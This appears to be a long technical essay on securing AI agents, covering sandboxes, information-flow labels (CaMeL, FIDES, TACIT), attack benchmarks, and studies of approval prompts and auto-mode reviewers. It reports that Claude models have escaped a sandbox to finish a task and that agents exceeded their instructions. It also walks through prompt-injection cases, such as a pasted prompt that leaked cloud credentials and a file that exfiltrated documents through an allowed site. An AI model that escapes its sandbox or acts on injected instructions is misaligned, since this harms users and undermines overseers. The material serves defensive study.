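How well a container isolates code depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example that removes network access, makes the files read-only, limits memory and runs everything as an ordinary user. Even with these settings, the container's system calls go directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape the container.

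Malicious code running in gVisor would first have to break through a substitute kernel. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* notes that this kernel is written in Go, a memory-safe language. According to Anthropic, gVisor barely slows calculations, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The slowdown would hardly matter for an agent reading a few invoices, but it might for one building a large program from thousands of small files.

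Firecracker starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. If a framework started a new machine for each of 200 tool calls, startup would take at most 25 seconds in total. The framework could avoid most of that delay by keeping one machine for the whole session, but files left by one call could then affect the next. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

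Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the code that manages them and emulates their hardware. WebAssembly is harder to use for general agents, because if a script calls Git or a PDF tool, those programs must also be compiled to WebAssembly.

### How companies choose

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different form of isolation for each of three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, where the code cannot access the user's computer. Claude Code offers an operating-system sandbox because developers need Claude to work on their own files and can usually judge a request to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because most of its users can't be expected to evaluate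 a shell command.

Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. The machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on their computers. Companies can retrieve logs from Cowork later, but the logs don't let them monitor the agent live.

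Cowork can also let an agent read and write in a folder but not delete anything. That would have kept the invoice folder from being deleted, although the agent could still have overwritten an invoice with nonsense.

The cloud version of Codex installs the software a task needs during a setup phase, which has access to the network and any secrets the user has provided. OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off network access before the agent starts. Gemini CLI supports gVisor, but users have to select it by name. *Environments in managed agents* describes remote sandboxes for agents that Google hosts, where developers can set their own network rules.

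### Fewer prompts, but some broken tools

A sandbox can greatly reduce the number of approval prompts, because a framework needs to ask less often when a command cannot reach much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts with its sandbox, but gives no details of how it measured this. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also says that sandboxing reduces approval fatigue, but gives no figure. Neither company reports whether users made better decisions about the remaining prompts.

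Some tools do not work inside a sandbox. In Claude Code, Docker fails, and so do most database drivers, because they ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. A script that looked up suppliers in the vendor database would fail even if the database's address were on the list of permitted sites. Wang and colleagues call Codex's network isolation safe but obstructive.

Anthropic's solution to the database problem is to run that one script outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. This is an escape hatch like Rust's unsafe block, with the added danger that the agent may be able to edit the script before running it. Anthropic advises users to approve each run and review the script. For the invoice agent, a separate lookup tool would be safer if it accepted only a supplier's name and the agent could not change its code.

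### Permitted sites and hidden credentials

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. In 25 repeat runs, Claude did so 24 times. Anthropic explains that defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. It concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack. The exercise supports this reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits in place.

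A list of permitted sites does not stop an agent from leaking data through a site on the list. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers, so its list included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was approved. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to also check whose account a request uses.

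The company now regards each entry on such a list as granting every function the site offers. A site where anyone can open an account and store files, such as GitHub, is therefore a risky entry. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex can also limit requests to types meant for fetching information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a script can still hide a short secret in the address of a page it requests.

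Keeping credentials outside the sandbox gives more precise control. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, it holds only a limited Git credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks this credential and the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the branch it may work on. The proxy then adds the real GitHub token, which the agent never sees and so can't leak.

The same arrangement would close a gap in the invoice agent's payment checks. A script that could read the bank login could contact the bank directly and skip every condition in `pay`. If the login stays with the payment tool outside the sandbox, and the bank's site is not on the script's list of allowed sites, the script has to use `pay` to make a payment.

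### Jing's benchmark

Few published studies measure how much a sandbox adds to other protections. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that checks an agent's proposed actions before running them. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action, and 32 deliberate faults.

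Jing compared eight variants of the system. The main results cover 117 of the disguised commands, leaving out five that could never have run.

| Variant | Successful attacks (of 117) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Rules on the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| All checks, without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| All checks, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

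The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. The rules on command text stopped more attacks in total, but they ran before the sandbox. Jing counted a request for human approval as a success for the attacker, because an unattended agent might approve its own request. If an attentive person had answered those requests, the rules would probably have stopped more attacks and left fewer for the sandbox.

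The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect, but none of them was among the five that the simulation had predicted, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. Three of the five commands that took effect deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, which the sandbox permits. Another gave an unclear result because of files the agent had created itself. The fifth deleted a file outside the workspace, which was a real failure of the sandbox's boundary.

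Jing got better evidence from a direct comparison, running 88 commands with the real sandbox on and then off. With it off, 45 more commands got through, and none that had got through before were blocked. Switching off the sandbox also removed the approval step, so the sandbox alone may not account for all 45, but chance cannot explain such a one-sided result.

With this protection, the system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 22%). Jing traces these refusals to rules that permitted work in folders where the sandbox did not allow writing. A framework can avoid this by deriving both the rules and the sandbox's limits from one set of permissions. Cognition's *Sandbox* describes such a design for the coding agent Devin, in which the permissions the user has granted determine the writable folders.

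Jing designed both the defence and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows computer. Jing froze the cases before testing, which reduced the risk of fitting them to the system, but another author might have thought of attacks that Jing's rules and sandbox both miss. The benchmark also starts from an existing harmful command, so it cannot measure how often a working agent would produce one. The results are good evidence that a sandbox catches disguised commands that text rules miss, but the exact rates may differ on other systems.

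### Containing harm without removing its cause

Sandboxes are more like the guard pages in Android's memory allocator than like Rust. Safe Rust prevents stray writes, whereas a guard page leaves the faulty code in place and makes a stray write end in a crash. A sandbox likewise leaves the model just as easy to mislead but limits what a misled model can do. Anthropic says that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk.

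Android's developers could measure the benefit of memory-safe languages by counting vulnerabilities, which fell. A sandbox would reduce the damage done when an attacker's text misleads a model, but not how often that happens, so a study that counted only those incidents would miss the benefit.

Containment also depends on the quality of the sandbox. Researchers found weaknesses in several agent sandboxes in 2026, and *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) discusses one of them. In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the sandbox has to withstand the agent's own problem-solving as well as outside attackers.

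Even a flawless sandbox cannot detect a harmful action sent through a permitted channel, such as a payment for a forged invoice. It also does not make a script's output trustworthy. Hidden text in a €900 invoice could lead the agent to write a script that reports €9,000. The script could run within its limits and return the false amount, and the payment would then pass the €10,000 check.

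## Checking where data goes with types and labels

The false €9,000 gets through because `pay` receives only a number, with no sign that it came from an outsider's invoice. Information-flow control labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, passes the labels on to anything computed from the data, and checks them before every tool call. The strictest version is the closest counterpart agents have to a memory-safe language. In it, the agent writes its plan as a program, which does not run if it would send data to a forbidden place.

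### Labels on an invoice

Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice A-207. Each piece of data gets one label showing whether the company trusts its source and another showing whether the data may leave the company.

| Data | Who wrote it | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request to pay invoice A-207 | The employee | Trusted | Public |
| The account number in Acme's email | Possibly an attacker | Untrusted | Public |
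| Acme's account number in the vendor database | Employees | Trusted | Secret |
| Bolt's prices, from an email | Bolt | Untrusted | Secret |

A result computed from several pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind:

label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

Here the ⊔ of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, and the ⊔ of public and secret is secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) pairs these labels with two rules. A tool with serious consequences, such as `pay`, runs only if all its arguments and the decision to call it are trusted. A tool that sends data out may send it only to people allowed to read it.

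If the agent copies the account number from the email into `pay`, the argument is untrusted and the call fails. The label follows the number through each step, so the call fails however convincing the email is, and whether a script or a second model extracted the number. The account number in the vendor database passes. The €9,000 is also taken from the email and fails, so the amount has to come from a purchase order.

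If the agent searches the database for a supplier name taken from an email, the account number it finds counts as untrusted, because an outsider chose the record. In this example the employee supplied the name Acme, so the account number stays trusted.

A single "secret" label would stop the company from discussing Bolt's prices even with Bolt, so Costa and colleagues also use sets of permitted readers. If the company and Bolt may read one email, and the company and Acme may read another, only the company may read a reply based on both. This rule would block the message telling Acme what Bolt charges, which the permission policy allowed because Acme's address was on file. The rule also catches honest mistakes. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, for example, an agent working through unanswered emails might send one colleague sales figures that another had shared in confidence.

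Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can tell for certain which parts of a prompt influenced the output. A cautious system has to assume that all of them did. Once the agent has read a single email, everything it does is untrusted and `pay` never runs. When Costa and colleagues tried this approach with GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Practical systems therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

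### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
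3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a reading model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they work as labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

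For the invoice, the planning model might write this:

```
email   = read_email(sender="Acme")
details = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount", email)
pay("Acme", details.account, details.amount, "A-207")
```

A hidden instruction in the email can fool the reading model, but all that model can do is fill in `details`. It cannot add a line to the plan that mails the vendor list to a stranger. It can still return the attacker's account number, so separating the models is not enough without labels. Under a policy that requires trusted arguments, the interpreter would refuse the last line. It would accept a plan that takes both values from the company's records:

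```
record = look_up("Acme")
order  = look_up_order("Acme")
pay("Acme", record.account, order.amount, "A-207")
```

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent. Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of its test tasks with provable security.

One drawback is that CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. A long plan can fail at the final payment, after the company has paid for all the model calls leading up to it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it starts. It converts the program into a map of every state the plan could reach, then uses a model checker, a program that explores all the paths through such a map, to look for violations. One of its rules is

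AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". Under this rule, whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. The rule would reject the first plan above before the agent opened the email. CaMeLoT then shows the planning model the path that broke the rule and prompts it for a repaired plan.

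Rules can also require events to happen in a certain order, such as a confirmation before a payment. CaMeLoT does not calculate how many times a loop will run, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still has to check anything that depends on actual values.

### Hiding untrusted text behind variables

CaMeL's planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any results. Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time:

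1. A tool returns its data with a label on each field. An email's body might be untrusted while its date is trusted.
2. FIDES replaces each untrusted field with the name of a variable. The model sees the name but not the text, so the conversation stays trusted.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES fills in the text and keeps its label.
4. If the model needs a fact from the text, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
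5. The model can open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.
6. FIDES checks the labels against a policy before it runs each tool call.

Some answers are too short to hold an instruction. If the model's query is whether an email contains an invoice, the yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. An attacker might reverse the answer but could not fit a command into it, so a FIDES policy can let the model read the answer and still make payments. A choice among 200 suppliers on file carries fewer than 8 bits (log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6). An attacker could steer the agent to the wrong supplier but could not introduce one that is not on file.

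Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 36 attack goals, without these restricted answers. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers judged were not. They also exclude attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as one that made it praise a particular destination.

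The protection cost many completed tasks. The averages below come from their results in AgentDojo's four environments when no attack was under way.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 61% |

FIDES did better than simple label tracking, but it completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent with GPT-4o, and 23 fewer with o1. The 6.3% loss that the paper highlights is for o1 with the policy checks off. Some tasks failed because the models confused variable names or asked for data they did not need. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. The second model also uses extra time and tokens, which the researchers had not tried to reduce.

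Two choices made the security test easier than real use would be. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. For `send_money`, the policy checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, not whether its arguments were. An attacker's account number, hidden in a variable, could have reached the payment tool. The stricter rule in the invoice example would block it, but the benchmark does not show how many additional legitimate tasks that rule would block.

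### Programs that cannot leak a secret

CaMeL and FIDES check labels while the agent is working. TACIT checks a program before any of it runs, using the types of the programming language Scala. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe these steps:

1. The agent writes a short Scala program instead of issuing separate tool calls, and submits it through MCP.
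2. The compiler works out which capabilities each part of the program uses. A capability here is a program value, such as an open file, that gives a power to any code holding it.
3. If a part uses a capability that its type does not allow, the compiler rejects the program. The agent sees the error and can try again.
4. An accepted program runs, but it can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library.

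TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. If Bolt's prices are in a protected file, the agent could write:

```
val prices = readClassified("bolt-prices.txt")
prices.map(text => addUp(text))                              // accepted
prices.map(text => sendReply("orders@acme.example", text))   // rejected
```

The `map` function applies another function to a wrapper's contents and wraps the result. It accepts only pure functions, which compute a result and do nothing else. Adding up prices is pure, but sending a reply is not, because it requires the power to send email. The function's type records this, so the compiler can check it. A pure function on text has the type `String -> String`, while one that uses a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} String` and can't be passed to `map`.

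If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the contents. To summarize a secret document, the agent can send the wrapper to a separate trusted model, and the summary comes back wrapped. The company that hosts the agent's main model never receives the secret. A sandbox could not ensure this, because reading the file and contacting the main model are both permitted.

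Types also limit how long a permission lasts. TACIT grants access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep access after the block ends. Permissions therefore don't build up over time, as they can under MCP.

All this depends on the agent being unable to get around the types. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids:

- unchecked casts and pattern matches, which could pass a value off as a different type
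- Scala's module of unsafe capability operations
- annotations that switch off the compiler's warnings about unchecked code
- reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call parts of itself that the types would hide
- global library functions that are not themselves safe

Library authors can bypass the checks by marking a module as safe after verifying it themselves, much as Rust programmers take responsibility for an unsafe block.

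The design treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker. It trusts the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled program, and the separate model that reads secrets. Researchers have proofs, checked by computer, for the core of the type system, but they have not yet proved that safe mode provides all its intended guarantees.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract secrets.

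| Model | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

Only 3 of the 13 leaks came from injections. The other 10 came from users who asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone in authority. Both models already resisted nearly all the injections, so this test could not show much improvement against those attacks. TACIT's design is stronger evidence for it than these counts are.

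Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of 300 software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. Compiling usually takes less than a second, and in the customer-service tests at most 8% of programs needed another attempt. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines of Scala.

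The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared the share of tasks completed with the figures in CaMeL's original paper.

| Environment | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

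Each system let through one of 963 attacks on o4-mini-high and none on Gemini. In TACIT's one failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended a different one. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task results comparable, which is generous to TACIT on o4-mini-high, where CaMeL did better in every environment and by 28 points in Workspace. They do not explain why Gemini failed nearly all the travel tasks with CaMeL.

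TACIT's wrapper protects secrets, but it does not stop an untrusted email from misleading the agent. If the agent may call `pay` with any account number, it can still pay an attacker. A library author could close this gap by defining a vendor account type whose values only `look_up` can create, and making `pay` accept only that type. A program that passed `pay` an account number from an email would then fail to compile. This is the same kind of safe abstraction as Google's `TrustedSqlString`.

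### What the guarantees leave out

None of the three systems checks whether a permitted answer is correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the reading model to produce an empty summary. The agent would then send the empty summary to the right person, which the policy allows.

Labels depend on people deciding correctly which sources a framework should trust. If a clerk copies an account number from a forged email into the vendor database, the number becomes trusted and `pay` accepts it. Broad labels make such errors more likely. For example, GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have pasted outside text into them.

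Mistakes in trusted code can also undo the protection. A tool might attach the wrong label, or a policy function might check the wrong argument. TACIT's types do not apply inside other programs that the agent starts, so protection there depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

Information can leak without anyone copying it. Suppose the agent emails Acme only if Bolt charges more than €4. Someone who sees the email and knows the rule learns something about Bolt's prices, even if the email doesn't mention Bolt. FIDES tracks direct copying but not this kind of inference. To prevent such inferences, a system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. TACIT likewise does not stop a program from revealing a secret through its running time.

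These systems are most limited on tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, a planner that never sees the email cannot select the right tools. Costa and colleagues found that in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent read. The share was 10% for travel tasks and 5% for workspace tasks. FIDES can handle some of these tasks with a yes-or-no question. For the others, someone has to decide to trust the text or approve the resulting actions. Like default-closed permissions, these systems therefore suit an agent with a fixed job better than a general assistant.

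Newer work tries to recover some of the lost tasks by tracking influence more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument, and NeuroTaint, which follows labels through both models and ordinary code. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier method that passes on a label only when the data affected the output. That method agreed with full tracking in at least 85% of cases. Such methods should allow more legitimate work, but a wrong estimate of influence could let an attacker's data through as trusted.

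### Why products have been slow to use labels

The survey by Wang and colleagues found no trust labels that users could see in any of its 21 products. They suggest that labels do not match how people think. Users can readily judge whether an action is risky, but they are not used to thinking of a data source as trusted or untrusted. Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that labelling takes too much effort, because the products had not adopted the low-effort designs either, including CaMeL, which can refuse an action when a label is missing.

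This is plausible, but they had not tested it in a user study. Besides the effort required of users, developers have to label every tool and write policies, and FIDES's results suggest that their product might then complete far fewer tasks. CaMeL and FIDES were only about a year old at the time of the survey. The survey also counted only labels that users can see, which excluded Salesforce's internal data labels.

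Microsoft has since released two versions of FIDES in which developers set the labels and users see a prompt only when an action would break a rule. If the difficulty is how users think about data, this design should largely avoid it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. GitHub's Copilot CLI has similar support for selected tools. Both versions are experimental and off by default.

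Even when a developer switches on FIDES in Agent Framework, it treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. In Microsoft's example, a bug report contains a hidden instruction for an agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. FIDES blocks the comment because the developer labelled the file-reading tool's output as private. Without that label, FIDES would have let the agent publish the passwords. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

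## Approval prompts and settings that switch protection off

Permission rules, sandboxes and labels all sometimes block an action the user wants, so how much they protect in daily use depends on how the override is designed. Android's developers use little `unsafe` code, which lets Rust programmers bypass some safety checks, and they review it closely. Many people, however, override their agents' protections so often that the default barely applies.

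### How Rust contains its exceptions

Android's developers cannot ban unsafe Rust, because an operating system must control hardware and call code in other languages, and the compiler cannot check either. Vander Stoep suggests some likely reasons why the unsafe blocks, about 4% of Android's Rust, have caused so few problems, but does not know for certain.

An unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on. If code inside the block reads an item from a list in the ordinary way, the program still checks the index. The block permits only a few extra operations, such as following a raw memory address. Developers enclose unsafe code in safe abstractions, so a reviewer can judge it by reading one module instead of every caller. The word "unsafe" marks the code that reviewers should check most closely. After the near miss in CrabbyAVIF, Google began preparing a training module whose topics include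 how to write comments explaining why a block is safe.

Agents' escape hatches differ from this in several ways.

| Escape hatch | Who decides | How often | Visible later | Expires | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe block | The programmer | Once, when writing the code | In the source code | No | Other programmers |
| Approving one action | The user | At every request | In the session's history | After the action | Usually nobody |
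| "Always allow" | The user | Once per rule | Often in a settings file | After the session in some products, never in others | Usually nobody |
| Skipping all prompts | The user | Once per session | In the session's history | When the user ends the session or changes mode | Usually nobody |

The last column reflects how few people check afterwards. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agents' actions. A user who switches off prompts also accepts commands before the model has written them, whereas a programmer who writes an unsafe block can see the code it covers.

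### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree about the work itself.

To test how vigilant people are when approving an agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six of the commands that the testers refused got past the model, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of commands blocked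 by less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Low stakes less easily explain why their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, although testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests all seemed similar.

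In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this than the rest (61% against 67%), and chance could easily explain the gap. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Warning people about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough.

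### From one click to a standing permission

Suppose the invoice agent asks to run `python extract.py`, and the clerk, tired of prompts, chooses to allow such commands permanently. A rule for that exact command would be fairly narrow, although the agent could still rewrite the script. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python command.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts, which are on by default, switched off.

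Of the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only Cursor and OpenClaw offered a way to reverse this "scope creep". Claude Code's auto mode now narrows permissions somewhat by setting aside rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for systems that learn permissions from a user's past decisions. A system trained on Claude Code's prompts could agree with users 97% of the time by approving everything.

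Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

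That may work for a long coding task, but a clerk cannot interrupt a payment that the bank has already accepted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. It attributes 80 of them partly to automatic approval and 31 partly to prompts that gave the user too little information. Nobody can calculate from these reports how much automatic approval adds to the risk without knowing how many people use it.

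### A second model as the reviewer

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK still started in manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those covered by the user's narrower rules.
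2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which records every change.
3. The reviewing model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on everything else, including shell commands. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the model reasons through the case and decides again.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, bring back manual prompts. If no user is present, the program stops.

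The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent cannot argue for a dangerous command. A separate filter checks tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change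 has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the share of artificial attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Evidence from everyday use suggests the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

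Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review cut successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only about two of 2,160 had succeeded without it. The test is therefore better evidence of the Claude models' own resistance than of how well Anthropic's reviewer works.

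### The dispute over human confirmation

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only they know what they want. Deleting every temporary file in a project may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how its owner uses those files. If the request leaves that out, even a perfect model cannot supply it. Auto mode's errors about consent support this argument. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool a model that checks it, a risk that auto mode partly addresses by restricting its view of the conversation.

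They also accept that current approval systems work badly and turn users into "OK-button machines". They compare this to the warnings browsers show when they cannot verify a website's identity, and write that people click through more than 90% of these without reading them. But the source they cite for this figure is a study of the alarms that security analysts handle at work.

Real browser use does not support the figure. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70% of Chrome's, but only 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. Rates of 90% or more came from laboratory studies of older warnings. In one such study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, a bias that may also have affected Anthropic's testers.

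People who click through a warning may still have paid attention to it. A fifth of the Firefox users who continued past a certificate warning also changed a default option on the way, so they made at least some deliberate choices.

The gap between the browsers matters for "always allow" buttons. Firefox required three clicks and by default saved the exception permanently, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who opened the same misconfigured site ten times could be counted ten times in Chrome but only once in Firefox, which may account for part of the gap. Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. The malware and phishing warnings, which were almost never false alarms, worked much better. Most agent prompts concern harmless actions, so they resemble the warnings that people learn to dismiss.

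Letting people write rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided | Extra actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
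| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Those who had to approve every action allowed only 40%. Yan did not randomly assign some of the rule writers and did not isolate the cause of the difference, but fewer prompts did not guarantee closer attention.

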